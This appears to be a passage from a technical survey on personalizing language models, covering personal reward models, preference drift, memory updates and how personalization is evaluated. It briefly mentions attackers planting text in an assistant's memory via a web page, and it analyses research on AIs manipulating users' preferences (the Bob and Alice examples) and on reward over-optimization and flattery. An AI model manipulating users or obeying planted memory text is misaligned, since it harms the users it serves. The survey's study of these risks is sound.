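On product reviews, the personal models had a slightly higher average correlation than the pooled model, 0.43 against 0.40, but they chose worse responses. For 25% of users, the personal model gave nearly the same score to everything and had a correlation below 0.1. The pooled model did not fail this way for any of them. Zhang and He tested the 20 users with the longest histories, so people with less data might get worse results.

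The pooled model did worse on titles for academic papers. Its scores correlated negatively with the true rewards on 46% of prompts, compared with 37% for the personal models, and on such prompts choosing from more responses does harm. The evidence that personalization worsens over-optimization is therefore mixed. Personal models were more likely to become useless for a particular user, but on this task they were less likely to rank worse responses higher. Shared wording is also a crude measure of what a user wants. Cai and colleagues warn that limited feedback could make the problem worse, but they did not test this.

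Zhang and He reduced both failures by training each personal model to predict a variance along with a score. The loss for a response with true score y is

½ ln v + (y − m)²/(2v)

where m is the predicted score and v is the predicted variance. When a response is hard to predict, the model can raise v, which reduces the response's influence on m. The model then ranks responses by m alone. With 30 responses, this method achieved 51% to 84% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, depending on the task. It was the only learned reward model for which more responses consistently helped on all five tasks.

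A developer can also limit how strongly the system acts on a personal score. In the tests of *T-POP*, results peaked at a moderate weight on the learned reward. For a new user, the system can start close to the shared policy and allow a larger KL divergence from it as relevant choices accumulate. The formula from Aouad and colleagues suggests raising this limit slowly, because going from 10 relevant choices to 100 adds only about 2.3 to the divergence that the data can support.

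## Following preferences that vary within one person

Additional choices help a system learn a user's preferences only while the older choices still reflect what the user wants. When recent choices contradict older ones, the system has to determine why.

Suppose a student asking about colleges picks the more detailed of two answers six times in a row. She then asks two questions about part-time jobs and picks the brief answer both times. She may have clicked carelessly, in which case the two choices are noise. She may want detail about colleges and brevity about jobs. She may have an exam the next day and want everything brief until then. Or her preference may have changed for good.

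Noise is more plausible than it looks. If students pick the answer they like less 20% of the time, 4% of those whose preferences have not changed will do it twice in a row. Among 10,000 such students, that makes 400 false signs of change. The four explanations do predict different choices later on:

| Explanation | College question today | Job question today | College question in a month | Job question in a month |
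|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed |
| New situation | Detailed | Brief | Detailed | Brief |
| Passing state | Brief | Brief | Detailed | Detailed |
| Lasting drift | Brief | Brief | Brief | Brief |

A college question today and a job question in a month would distinguish all four explanations. If 20% of choices are errors, one choice at each point identifies the right explanation 64% of the time, and taking the majority of three choices at each point raises this to 80%. Collecting more data today cannot replace the month's wait, because a passing state and lasting drift look identical until the state has passed. Both call for the same answers today, so the system can act before the two can be distinguished, as long as it does not yet overwrite what it has stored.

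### Matching the update to the kind of change

*CAPTURE* builds test conversations around four kinds of preference change: abrupt drift, gradual drift, recurring drift and context switches. After abrupt drift, a system should replace the stored preference. During gradual drift, it should adjust the preference in small steps, since no single choice marks the change. With recurring drift or a context switch, it should keep both preferences and record when each one applies.

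The system in *CAPTURE* chooses among six actions whenever a new statement relates to a stored preference. It can keep the old preference, add a new one, narrow the old one to a particular situation, replace it, set the new statement aside until something confirms it, or ask the user. A statement set aside cannot affect any response, and the system deletes it if nothing confirms it within about two weeks.

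The system also loses confidence in stored preferences at different rates. Confidence is proportional to exp(−γt), where t is the number of days since the preference was last confirmed. The rate γ is 0.01 for stable preferences, 0.1 for those tied to a project or subject, and 0.5 for the goals of a single session, so confidence halves in about 69, 7 and 1.4 days respectively. When the researchers learned the rates during training, all three moved towards a single value, and the share of genuine preference changes that the system followed fell by 3.1 percentage points.

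On context switches, the system correctly narrowed the old preference 71% of the time, compared with 4% for a simpler memory that replaces any preference a new statement contradicts. On abrupt drift, it only tied with a memory that favours recent statements. Across all the tests, its responses beat those of a model without personalization 71.5% of the time, compared with 66.1% for the replacing memory. A plainer system trained on the same examples of correct actions reached 69.3%, so more than half of the lead over the replacing memory came from the training examples. Language models wrote the test conversations, but the lead was almost as large, at 4.5 points, on the histories of 40 real participants.

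Asking the user avoids the wait for more evidence. *CAPTURE* includes a proof, for the decision whether to accept a new statement as genuine, that asking is worthwhile when

cost of asking + chance of a wrong reply < chance of a wrong decision without asking

with the cost measured as a fraction of the harm from a wrong decision. If the system would be wrong 30% of the time and users answer such questions incorrectly 5% of the time, a question is worth asking as long as the annoyance costs less than a quarter as much as a mistake. The system asks about once in every 13 interactions.

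An attacker can also imitate drift by planting text in the assistant's memory, for example through a web page that the assistant reads.

### Preferences that depend on the situation

A system can handle context switches by keeping a separate preference for each situation, but it then has less data for each one. In the earlier one-weight example, 20 consistent choices gave an 89% prediction. If those choices were spread evenly over four situations and the system fitted each one separately, each prediction would be based on five choices and would be only 76%. Splitting is worthwhile when the preferences differ enough between situations to outweigh this loss.

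The model must also be able to act on opposite preferences. To test this, Wang, Lin and colleagues built a dataset of 4,652 examples called Value Conflict Dilemma (*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, 2026). Each multiple-choice question describes a situation and offers two to five courses of action, each labelled with one of two opposing preferences, such as taking risks or avoiding them. The model must choose according to the preference given in the prompt.

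Their training method, preference-paired fine-tuning, uses both sides of each conflict in the same update. For a situation x with a suitable response for each preference, the loss is

−λ₊ · ln π(y₊ | x, p₊) − λ₋ · ln π(y₋ | x, p₋)

where p₊ and p₋ are the opposing preferences, y₊ and y₋ are the responses that suit them, and the λs set how much each side counts. The table shows how often two models picked an option that matched the preference in the prompt.

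| Training | Qwen2.5 3B, p₊ | Qwen2.5 3B, p₋ | Llama 3.1 8B, p₊ | Llama 3.1 8B, p₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, preference described in the prompt | 48.3% | 63.5% | 48.3% | 55.5% |
| Fine-tuning on p₊ only | 85.3% | 35.3% | 94.2% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuning on p₋ only | 33.7% | 85.6% | 66.6% | 88.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on both | 85.1% | 74.2% | 90.1% | 83.1% |
| Preference-paired fine-tuning | 88.3% | 81.8% | 91.7% | 86.0% |

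Training the smaller model on one preference made it much worse at following the other. A user who took risks with money but not with health would get poor advice from such a model in one of the two areas, whatever the prompt. Training on both preferences fixes most of this problem. Putting both in the same update adds an average of 5.4 points for the smaller model and 2.3 for the larger. On a third model, Qwen2.5 7B, this paired method beat ordinary fine-tuning on both preferences by 15 points, but DPO on both preferences by only 1.6.

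The training examples were all multiple-choice, yet the written answers improved too. GPT-4o rated how well the Llama model's answers matched the requested preference on a ten-point scale, and the average rose from 6.0 to 7.3 for p₊ and from 8.3 to 8.6 for p₋.

In these tests, the model is told which preference applies, but an assistant usually has to infer it. Wang and colleagues also report that their model can infer a preference from a small amount of user history in the prompt, with a 44.76% improvement over single-preference models. Even so, a user's past caution does not show whether they will take a risk this time.

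### Memories that go out of date

Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer interviewed for Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, told a chatbot that he had a wife and three children. After they separated, he had to tell it about the separation so that it would leave his wife out of a trip he was planning. The chatbot then brought up the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule and when he complained about a bad day at work. It also mentioned his diet when he asked for restaurants for a holiday, though he didn't intend to diet on that trip. The stored facts were correct, but the chatbot used them in the wrong situations. He now uses separate chatbots for separate parts of his life.

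Del Rosario corrected his record himself, but *HorizonBench* tests what happens when a user mentions a change in their life without saying how it affects their preferences. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. An assistant that answers with more questions has remembered the preference she stated but missed the change.

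Real conversations do not show when a preference changed, so the benchmark uses generated ones. A program first sets what each simulated user prefers and when a life event changes that preference, and language models then write six months of conversation to match. The benchmark has 360 users, with about 4,300 turns each, and 4,245 questions. Each question offers five responses that reflect different preferences. If the preference has changed since the user first expressed it, one of the wrong responses fits the old preference.

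The researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks to decide how often life events should change preferences. Participants named an experience planned for the next two weeks and six preferences it might affect, then rated those preferences on a seven-point scale before and after. The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, and 17.5% of 470 events met this standard. Some of those ratings might have moved anyway, since the count doesn't adjust for ordinary variation between surveys.

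The most accurate of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The questions are unusually hard because the researchers kept only those that five models all answered incorrectly without the conversation history. Loosening this filter to keep questions that at least three of the five got wrong raised average accuracy by 11.9 points.

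On average, 29.2% of a model's wrong answers matched the outdated preference, compared with the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong responses. All 25 models were above 25%. All 25 were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 points. The models therefore consistently tend to stick with old preferences, but this explains only a small part of their low scores. The tendency was stronger in a separate set of shorter histories, where users had expressed the preference in question within the previous two weeks. In that set, 47.7% of wrong answers matched the outdated preference.

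A smaller test shows that the models miss these changes because they fail to infer them, even when given all the relevant conversations. For 200 questions, the researchers kept only the conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later mentions of the new preference. The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 27.0% and 58.0%, slightly below their scores with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points.

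The intended conclusions were usually reasonable. Given the old preference and the user's messages about the event, at least two of three people picked the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases. But these people knew which event mattered, and the program had already decided that it changed something. In the 13-week study, more than 80% of events did not change preferences by the researchers' standard, so an assistant that rewrote a user's preferences after every new job or house move would usually be wrong. It would do better to trust the old preference less after such an event and check whether it still holds.

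Better search does not solve the problem, because a message about a new job rarely mentions how the user likes questions answered. BM25, a word-matching search method, found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, less than the 22.1% expected from picking messages at random. Replacing the full history with BM25's results reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also scored lower, at 21.5% and 42.0%, when they took notes on the relevant conversations and answered from those notes.

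A memory that keeps only the latest version of each fact loses earlier preferences that the user may return to or that may still hold in some situations. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) adds a log that records the old entry, the new entry, the reason for the change and the evidence for it. The system normally reads the current memory and consults the log when a question depends on an earlier version. This improved average results by only 1.5% on tests that covered changing software and computer tasks as well as changing preferences.

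### How quickly to forget

A system that learns from a user's choices can track changes in their preferences by giving more weight to recent choices. The simplest version uses only the last n choices. With a smaller n, the system detects a change sooner but is more easily misled by errors.

Suppose 80% of the student's choices match her preference, and the assistant gives her whichever kind of answer she picked most often in her last n choices. While her preference is stable, an assistant that uses five choices is wrong 5.8% of the time, which is how often three or more of the five go against her preference. One that uses 21 choices is wrong 0.1% of the time.

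Now suppose her preference reverses, and she makes one new choice after each answer. The first n + 1 answers after the reversal contain an average of (n + 1)/2 wrong ones, because the errors made early in the changeover mirror the correct answers given late in it. After that, the assistant returns to its ordinary error rate, e. The expected number of wrong answers among the first T is

(n + 1)/2 + (T − n − 1) · e

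| Choices used | Error rate while stable | Wrong in 25 answers | Wrong in 200 answers | Wrong in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.6 | 40.6 | 200.6 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 4.1 | 14.2 | 60.6 |
| 11 | 1.2% | 6.2 | 8.2 | 17.5 |
| 21 | 0.1% | 11.0 | 11.2 | 11.9 |

If a user's preference reverses every 25 answers, a window of five choices works best among those compared. The best window is 11 choices for a reversal every 200 answers and 21 for a reversal every 1,000. No single window suits every preference, which is a good reason for the separate fading rates in *CAPTURE*.

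A system can also use a long window until the evidence for a change is strong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the student's preference has just reversed. Each choice that contradicts the old preference is four times as likely if the preference has reversed as if it hasn't (80% against 20%). Two such choices in a row raise the chance of a reversal to 14%, and four raise it to 72%. This calculation separates change from noise but does not show whether the change will last.

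### Updating the model as the user changes

*SPRInG* applies selective forgetting to a user's private adapter. At each update, it trains the adapter only on the 30% of new texts with the highest drift score:

score = −ln(p_adapter / p_base) + α · ln p_base

Here p_adapter and p_base are the probabilities that the model gives the user's text with and without the adapter, averaged over tokens on a log scale. The first term is high when the adapter predicts the new text worse than the base model does. The second term lowers the score of text to which the base model gives low probability, since it may be garbled. In the experiments, α is 1.

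Suppose the base model gives a new product review an average log probability of −2.0. If the adapter raises that average to −1.5, it already captures the user's style and the score is −2.5. If the adapter lowers it to −2.4, the score is −1.6, so the review is more likely to enter the training set. Garbled text with log probabilities of −6.0 for the base model and −6.5 with the adapter would score −5.5.

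The researchers sorted the writing of 100 academics and 100 Amazon reviewers by date and divided each person's texts into five periods. They updated the adapters after each period and measured the word overlap between the model's text and the person's own (ROUGE-1, maximum 1).

| Texts used for updates | Paper abstracts | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| All | 0.300 | 0.309 |
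| 30% with the lowest scores | 0.284 | 0.309 |
| 30% at random | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| 30% with the highest scores | 0.324 | 0.313 |

On abstracts, training on everything was no better than having no adapter, and its score fell from 0.319 in the first period after the starting one to 0.282 in the last. Training on a random 30% gave half the improvement that the drift score did on abstracts, and did almost as well as the drift score on reviews. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training less.

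The full system also keeps up to 50 texts that the updated adapter still predicts poorly. When one of them is relevant to a new request, the system runs the model with and without it in the prompt and averages the two sets of word probabilities. This raised the results to 0.350 on abstracts and 0.326 on reviews, so the saved texts improved the results on abstracts more than the selective updates did. The drift score cannot distinguish lasting drift from a new situation or a passing state, because all three produce text that the adapter predicts poorly. The researchers acknowledge that abrupt topic changes can cause false alarms.

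A system can avoid retraining by storing information about the user outside the weights. *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model twice on each of a user's past texts, once with related material from the same user in the prompt and once with material from other people. The difference between the model's internal states in the two runs gives a direction that should represent the user's influence. For a new request, the system averages the directions from the most relevant past texts and adds the result to the model's internal state as the model writes. To include a new text, the system stores one more pair of directions.

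The researchers tested how well this holds up over time by building the directions from journalists' earlier headlines and evaluating the system on three later periods.

| Method | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past examples in the prompt | 0.162 | 0.129 | 0.149 |
| Adapter per user | 0.175 | 0.150 | 0.156 |
| Best other steering method | 0.171 | 0.151 | 0.166 |
| Fleet Pilot | 0.179 | 0.153 | 0.178 |

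The figures are again ROUGE-1. Fleet Pilot led in every period, but by less than 0.004 in two of them. On a related measure that takes word order into account, another steering method beat it in the third period. Nearly every method did worst in the middle period and recovered afterwards. If outdated preferences were the main difficulty, scores should have kept falling, so the periods probably differ in how predictable the headlines were.

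### Learning from what users say next

Most users never rate an answer, but many reply to it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn these replies into training data. After the user responds, the method puts the reply into the prompt and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of its original answer. The training signal for token i is

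A_i = ln[π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)]

where o is the user's reply. Suppose the model began an email with "Hey" and the user asked for something more formal. If the reply lowers the probability of "Hey" from 10% to 2%, the signal is −1.6, and training makes the word less likely next time. When the reply has nothing to do with the answer, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model hardly changes.

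The researchers tested the method on simulated users. For a user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, the trained model beat its starting version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. In another run, they reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model quickly unlearned the old style and adopted the new one.

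A longer experiment introduced three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each. The model learned each new preference without losing the earlier ones. Together, the two experiments suggest that training on replies suits abrupt drift, because it removes an old preference when the user's new replies contradict it and otherwise leaves it largely intact.

They do not cover the other explanations for the student's two choices. The simulated users' preferences held for hundreds of interactions at a time, but a real user who writes "shorter, please" may just be in a hurry. Each such reply moves the weights towards brevity in general, and the method does not record the circumstances. A user who wanted brief answers at work and long ones at home might therefore keep shifting the model between the two, unless the prompts made clear which kind was wanted.

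### When the assistant changes the preference

A user's preferences can change for reasons outside the system, but the assistant can also change them. If it spends a year advising a student only about cost, she may stop caring about anything else, and a system that tracks drift will record her new preference as a success.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The person has a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge events. Each AI action a can change both the outside world, from s to s′, and θ. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) for the same event depends on which version of the person judges it. If no single policy is best by the standards of every version the person could become, the model alone does not determine what the AI should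 do.

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first and gives the first step a reward of −100. Once he believes the theories, he gives each further step +100. Suppose leaving him alone earns nothing. Over ten steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. An AI that maximizes the total will therefore convert Bob against his original wishes, even if its only aim is to satisfy him. If the original Bob judged all ten steps at −100 each, the total would be −1,000.

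Developers have several candidates for whose judgement should count.

**The person at each moment.** This objective adds up R_θt, the reward according to the person's state at the time, and is the one under which the system converts Bob. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning use it implicitly, because they count each click as it happens. The paper also shows that, under weak conditions, planning far enough ahead with this objective always creates an incentive to influence people. Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but can introduce others.

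**The earlier self.** Judging everything by the initial state θ₀ protects the original Bob. But if Bob already believes the theories when the developer learns his preferences, the AI will keep supplying them. Under the same objective, a therapy chatbot would encourage a user's unhealthy thoughts because he endorsed them at the start, even if he would have come to question them. The objective can also push people to change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his earlier self would urge him to become a poet.

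An AI could instead aim for whatever the person's later self approves of, but this rule would justify any influence that leads the person to approve of it. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. In the end, she is content with fast food and approves of how the assistant treated her, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

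A cautious AI could influence people only when all versions of them would agree that the change was an improvement. This rule blocks the manipulation of Bob and Alice, but it also rules out much ordinary help, since teaching and therapy often change what people want. In many settings, the rule permits the AI only to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also point out that the mathematics doesn't determine which self deserves more weight. If the AI were introducing Bob to classical music, which he disliked at first and later loved, the numbers could be the same, but most people would approve.

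The argument concerns incentives, and the researchers chose the rewards in their examples to make the conflict clear. It does not show how often deployed assistants change people's preferences, or that training would find these strategies in practice. A model trained to make each reply suit the user's current wishes also has less incentive to change them than one trained on satisfaction over months, although it can still learn to flatter.

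For most preferences, such as response length or tone, an assistant can sensibly follow what the user wants now, and little harm follows if the preference later changes back. Alice's request is different because she made it to bind her later self. If she later orders fast food, the assistant could remind her of the rule and ask whether she wants to lift it. This gives her earlier wish some weight without giving the assistant the power to enforce it.

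## Testing whether personalization worked

Personalization benefits a user only if the reward model ranks the user's choices correctly, the policy uses that ranking, the responses change as a result, and the user prefers the new responses. Most researchers measure only the ranking because it is easy to check. They hold back some of a user's recorded choices and count how many the reward model predicts.

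Reward-guided decoding requires a reward model to score unfinished responses, and a model that ranks finished responses correctly may still score unfinished ones badly. Even sensible scores can be too weak to change the output. In the earlier example, the language model gave "costs" a 20% probability of coming next and "rankings" 60%. If the reward model doubles the odds of "costs" relative to "rankings", "costs" is still only two thirds as likely, so a system that always picks the most likely word still writes "rankings". A student who cares about cost then sees the same answer as before, even though the policy has moved towards her preference.

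Even if the student's profile changes the assistant's answer, she may not like the new answer any better. An assistant uses her profile without helping her if it begins with "Since money is tight for you" and then gives its usual advice.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly concludes from research on over-optimization that high accuracy on familiar kinds of choices does not ensure that the resulting policy behaves well. Combining several reward models makes scores more reliable under distribution shift but leaves some errors that a policy can exploit.

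### From predicting choices to writing text

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested every step of personalization but did not ask the users themselves. It compared LoRe, PReF, VPL and PAL with pooled reward models, P-DPO and prompts that contain examples from the user. The reward models steered language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters through reward-guided decoding. The tests used three datasets and included users held out of training.

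The researchers introduced policy accuracy to check whether the decoder acts on a user's preferences. The decoder gives each token a score that combines reward and log probability. Policy accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the tokens of the response the user chose have a higher average score than those of the rejected one.

LoRe reached a policy accuracy of about 81% on a dataset of summaries with simple preferences, so a personal reward model can shift the decoder's scores in the right direction.

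Personalization did worse on PRISM, which contains real conversations. On the part of the test set used for the main comparison, the pooled reward model correctly predicted 77.9% of choices, ahead of PReF at 74.3%, VPL at 68.4% and LoRe at 66.0%. The pooled model also came first on the full test set. Its lead over PReF is about as large as the spread in its own results, so the order of those two is uncertain, but no personal reward model showed a benefit from personalization. With the 7-billion-parameter language model, policy accuracy was 64.5% for the pooled model, 63.8% for VPL and 57.6% for LoRe.

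Across the study, methods that ranked choices better were only slightly more likely to have higher policy accuracy. The rank correlation between the two measures (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) ranged from 0.08 to 0.31.

The third dataset, Pref-LaMP, also records what each user wrote. The task is to write a title for an academic paper, and the test compares the system's title with the author's own. The table shows results for the largest language model. Word overlap is measured by ROUGE-1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

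| Method | Choices predicted | Policy accuracy | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | – | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| Pooled reward model, second version | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 37.6 |
| Examples in the prompt | – | – | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

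LoRe's accuracy in predicting choices was 19 percentage points lower than the pooled model's, yet the titles produced with each overlapped equally with the authors' own. The second pooled model had the highest policy accuracy but produced some of the worst titles. VPL's average is low partly because its results varied greatly between runs. No reward model improved on the unpersonalized titles by more than about half a point, so when guidance at these settings didn't make the titles worse, it probably changed little of the text.

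Rezk and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens is part of the problem. Even if the decoder scores most tokens well, one badly scored token can make the rest of a title go wrong.

Policy accuracy also depends on what the language model had already learned, not just on the reward model. PReF predicted choices barely better than chance, and VPL did worse than chance, but both had a policy accuracy of around 70%. Most of that accuracy probably came from the language model, which may already assign a higher probability to an author's title than to the rejected one. The relevant measure is therefore the gain in policy accuracy over the same language model without guidance.

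Retrieved examples beat the best guided method by 2.9 points with the 7-billion-parameter model and by 1.7 points with the 3-billion-parameter model. The best guided method scored about 1.5 points higher with the two smaller models. Larger models appear to make better use of examples, which is a good reason to include a well-designed prompt in any comparison.

### Circular evaluation

Guided responses in the study won up to 99.9% of comparisons judged by the same reward model that had guided them. The titles showed no such improvement when the researchers compared them with the authors' own titles.

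A win rate like this requires no knowledge of the user. Suppose a reward model's scores are pure noise. A system generates N responses, keeps the one with the highest score, and compares it with one ordinary response. All N + 1 scores are random draws, so the ordinary response has the highest score only once in N + 1 times. The selected response therefore wins

N / (N + 1)

of the comparisons. This is 94% for 16 responses and 99.9% for 999, although the user would prefer the selected response only half the time. Guided decoding offers even more opportunities to raise the score, because the system chooses again at every token. With ten candidates for each of 12 tokens, it could in principle reach a trillion different titles.

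Evaluating a policy with the same reward model used to train it is circular. If the reward model wrongly predicts that a student likes price lists, the policy learns to write price lists and the test scores them highly. A high win rate then shows that the policy has learned to raise the score, but not whether the student prefers its responses.

Using a different judge helps only if that judge has independent information about the user. In the P-DPO experiment with six simulated users, GPT-4 was both annotator and judge, so the judge had no independent information. Rezk and colleagues add that a language-model judge only ranks methods against one another, and users may still be dissatisfied with the top-ranked one.

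### Limits of the title experiment

The comparison on Pref-LaMP favours prompting in one respect, because the same small reward models guided language models of every size. When the language model grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the prompting methods had a much more capable model to interpret the examples, while the guided methods still relied on the same reward models. A larger reward model might score unfinished titles better.

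Some of the methods also differed from their original versions. PReF was designed to compare two complete responses, so Rezk and colleagues changed it to score one partial response at a time. They also trained it on about 27,000 real choices from PRISM, whereas the original used 90,450 simulated ones. The real data lack the overlap between users that PReF needs to set its starting values. The poor result suggests that PReF may not work on ordinary conversation data, but given these differences, it does not refute the original result.

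Rezk and colleagues report that they could not reproduce LoRe's published results. Cai and colleagues also obtained a lower score for LoRe on PRISM than LoRe's developers did. The developers of the criticized methods do not appear to have published a reply.

Paper titles are a narrow test of personalization because the abstract largely determines a title's content, and there are few good ways to summarize an abstract in a dozen words. Zhang and He found that their language model sometimes repeated a title when they sampled 30, which rarely happened with longer texts. Each abstract also comes with only one author's title, so the benchmark has no cases of two people wanting incompatible titles for the same paper. The pooled model's 85% accuracy suggests that recognizing the author's choice required little knowledge of the author.

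Word overlap is a crude measure of success. If an author wrote "How students choose a college", the title "How students choose a major" scores 80 because it shares four of the five words, even though it describes a different paper. "What decides where undergraduates enrol" means nearly the same thing as the original but scores zero because it shares no words. Retrieved examples also scored higher on BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings (72.2 to 70.8), so their advantage doesn't come only from matching exact wording.

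The study provides less evidence about methods that train the language model. P-DPO has the same result at all four model sizes, so the researchers probably trained only one model. Its word overlap of 40.7 is slightly above the smallest unpersonalized model's 40.3, and comparing it with a 7-billion-parameter model would be unfair. In Sui and colleagues' experiments, private adapters beat retrieved history on paper titles by three points. User vectors and shared adapters use few enough resources to be alternatives to guided decoding, which Rezk and colleagues call the only approach that can serve many users.

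The study is good evidence against selecting a reward model by accuracy alone, but weaker evidence against personal reward models in general, because it did not include large reward models, long answers or users' own judgements of the results.

### Benchmarks that score reward models

*Personalized RewardBench* also tests whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the text it helps produce. The benchmark contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered the points and another that avoided them.

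Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the responses, achieved the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, 75.94%. Like the other models in the main comparison, it did not see the user's profile. When the researchers gave it the list of points, its accuracy rose to 98–99%, so most pairs have a clear answer for a judge that knows what the user needs.

A score below 76% can reflect differences in general quality and style as well as personalization, though. The researchers intended the two responses to differ only in how well they suited the user, but human raters also rated the rejected ones lower for general quality. On questions about society and culture, for example, the chosen responses averaged 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. A simple classifier that used only stylistic features, such as common function words or sentence length, picked the right response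 61% to 65% of the time, and several reward models did little better.

Adding users' past questions to the input made general reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of points the user probably wanted. Information about a user therefore helps only if the reward model can infer what it implies for the current question.

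The researchers then used six reward models to improve a small language model's answers, either by choosing the best of 16 responses or by reinforcement learning. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 against each user's list. The untrained model averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Average accuracy | Best of 16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
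| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model produced the best answers, but the least accurate one came second on both tests. The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. The paper presents these correlations as strong predictive value because two older benchmarks did worse. With only six models, however, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

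The reinforcement learning results also show that a reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still make a policy worse. Two of the six trained policies scored below the untrained model. The researchers had set the KL penalty to zero, which left the policies free to over-optimize the reward.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models follow preferences stated in the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles and a prompt to suit each response. Each prompt also has two paraphrases. In one task, which asks for the meaning of "armed robbery", a request for a precise legal definition calls for the short formal response, while a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers calls for the long casual one.

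The best of 24 reward models picked the right response from a pair 69.97% of the time. The highest accuracy for picking the best of four responses was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. Best-of-N selection works only if the reward model scores the right response above every alternative, so accuracy on pairs overstates how useful the model will be for choosing among several drafts.

Rewording the prompt often changed the ranking. The reward model with the best accuracy on pairs ranked the four responses in the same order for all three versions of a prompt only 58% of the time. A much larger language model, which listed the responses from best to worst, was almost as accurate but kept the same order only 16% of the time. This measure is strict, since swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure even though the user would see the same response.

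Zhou and Li generated all the prompts and responses with language models and did not test whether a higher score leads to better text. The benchmark also leaves out the hardest part of personalization, inferring the preference, because the prompt already makes it clear. Failures would probably be worse when a system has to infer the preference from a few past choices.

### What people think of personalized answers

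Human judgements are less favourable to personalization than automated ones. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used real conversations to test three steps: describing the user, deciding which parts of the description matter for a new prompt, and writing the answer. Three people judged the results at each step.

Language models often inferred too much about users. The share of doubtful or wrong descriptions was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for simulated ones. Just over half of the faulty descriptions inferred a lasting trait from narrow evidence, such as deciding that someone was learning French after a single translation request. In a trial with 250 descriptions, a small model trained on human judgements flagged unsupported descriptions for revision, and acceptance rose from 58% to above 90%.

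The models also used too much of what they had inferred. People considered about 20% of the descriptions relevant to a given prompt, while language models selected 40% to 60%. One model rated a user's creativity as relevant to explaining a basic term in music theory. The five language models agreed with one another more than the people did, so agreement among several automated judges would not have been good evidence that they were right.

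In the final step, the researchers gave the models only descriptions that most of the human judges had considered relevant. People still rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than generic ones. Their average rating was 3.18 on a scale from 1 (strongly favours the generic answer) to 5 (strongly favours the personalized one), where 3 is neutral. The language-model judges' average ratings were between 3.41 and 4.02.

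The judges' ratings had correlations of 0.11 to 0.38 with the average human rating, and reward models trained on human ratings reached only about 0.3. These figures look worse than they are, because the three people had a correlation of only 0.325 with one another. If the raters were interchangeable, a fourth person's expected correlation with the average of the other three would be

0.325 / √((1 + 2 × 0.325)/3) = 0.44

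A perfect predictor of the raters' shared opinion would reach 0.77. The best automated judges were therefore not much worse than another human rater, but all of them predicted individuals' opinions poorly.

Several model judges gave higher scores to responses that mentioned the user with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", while people showed almost no preference for them. Models that wrote such phrases more often also tended to reward them more when judging, although this comparison covered only five models. A developer who relies on one of these judges may end up with an assistant that keeps reminding users what it knows about them.

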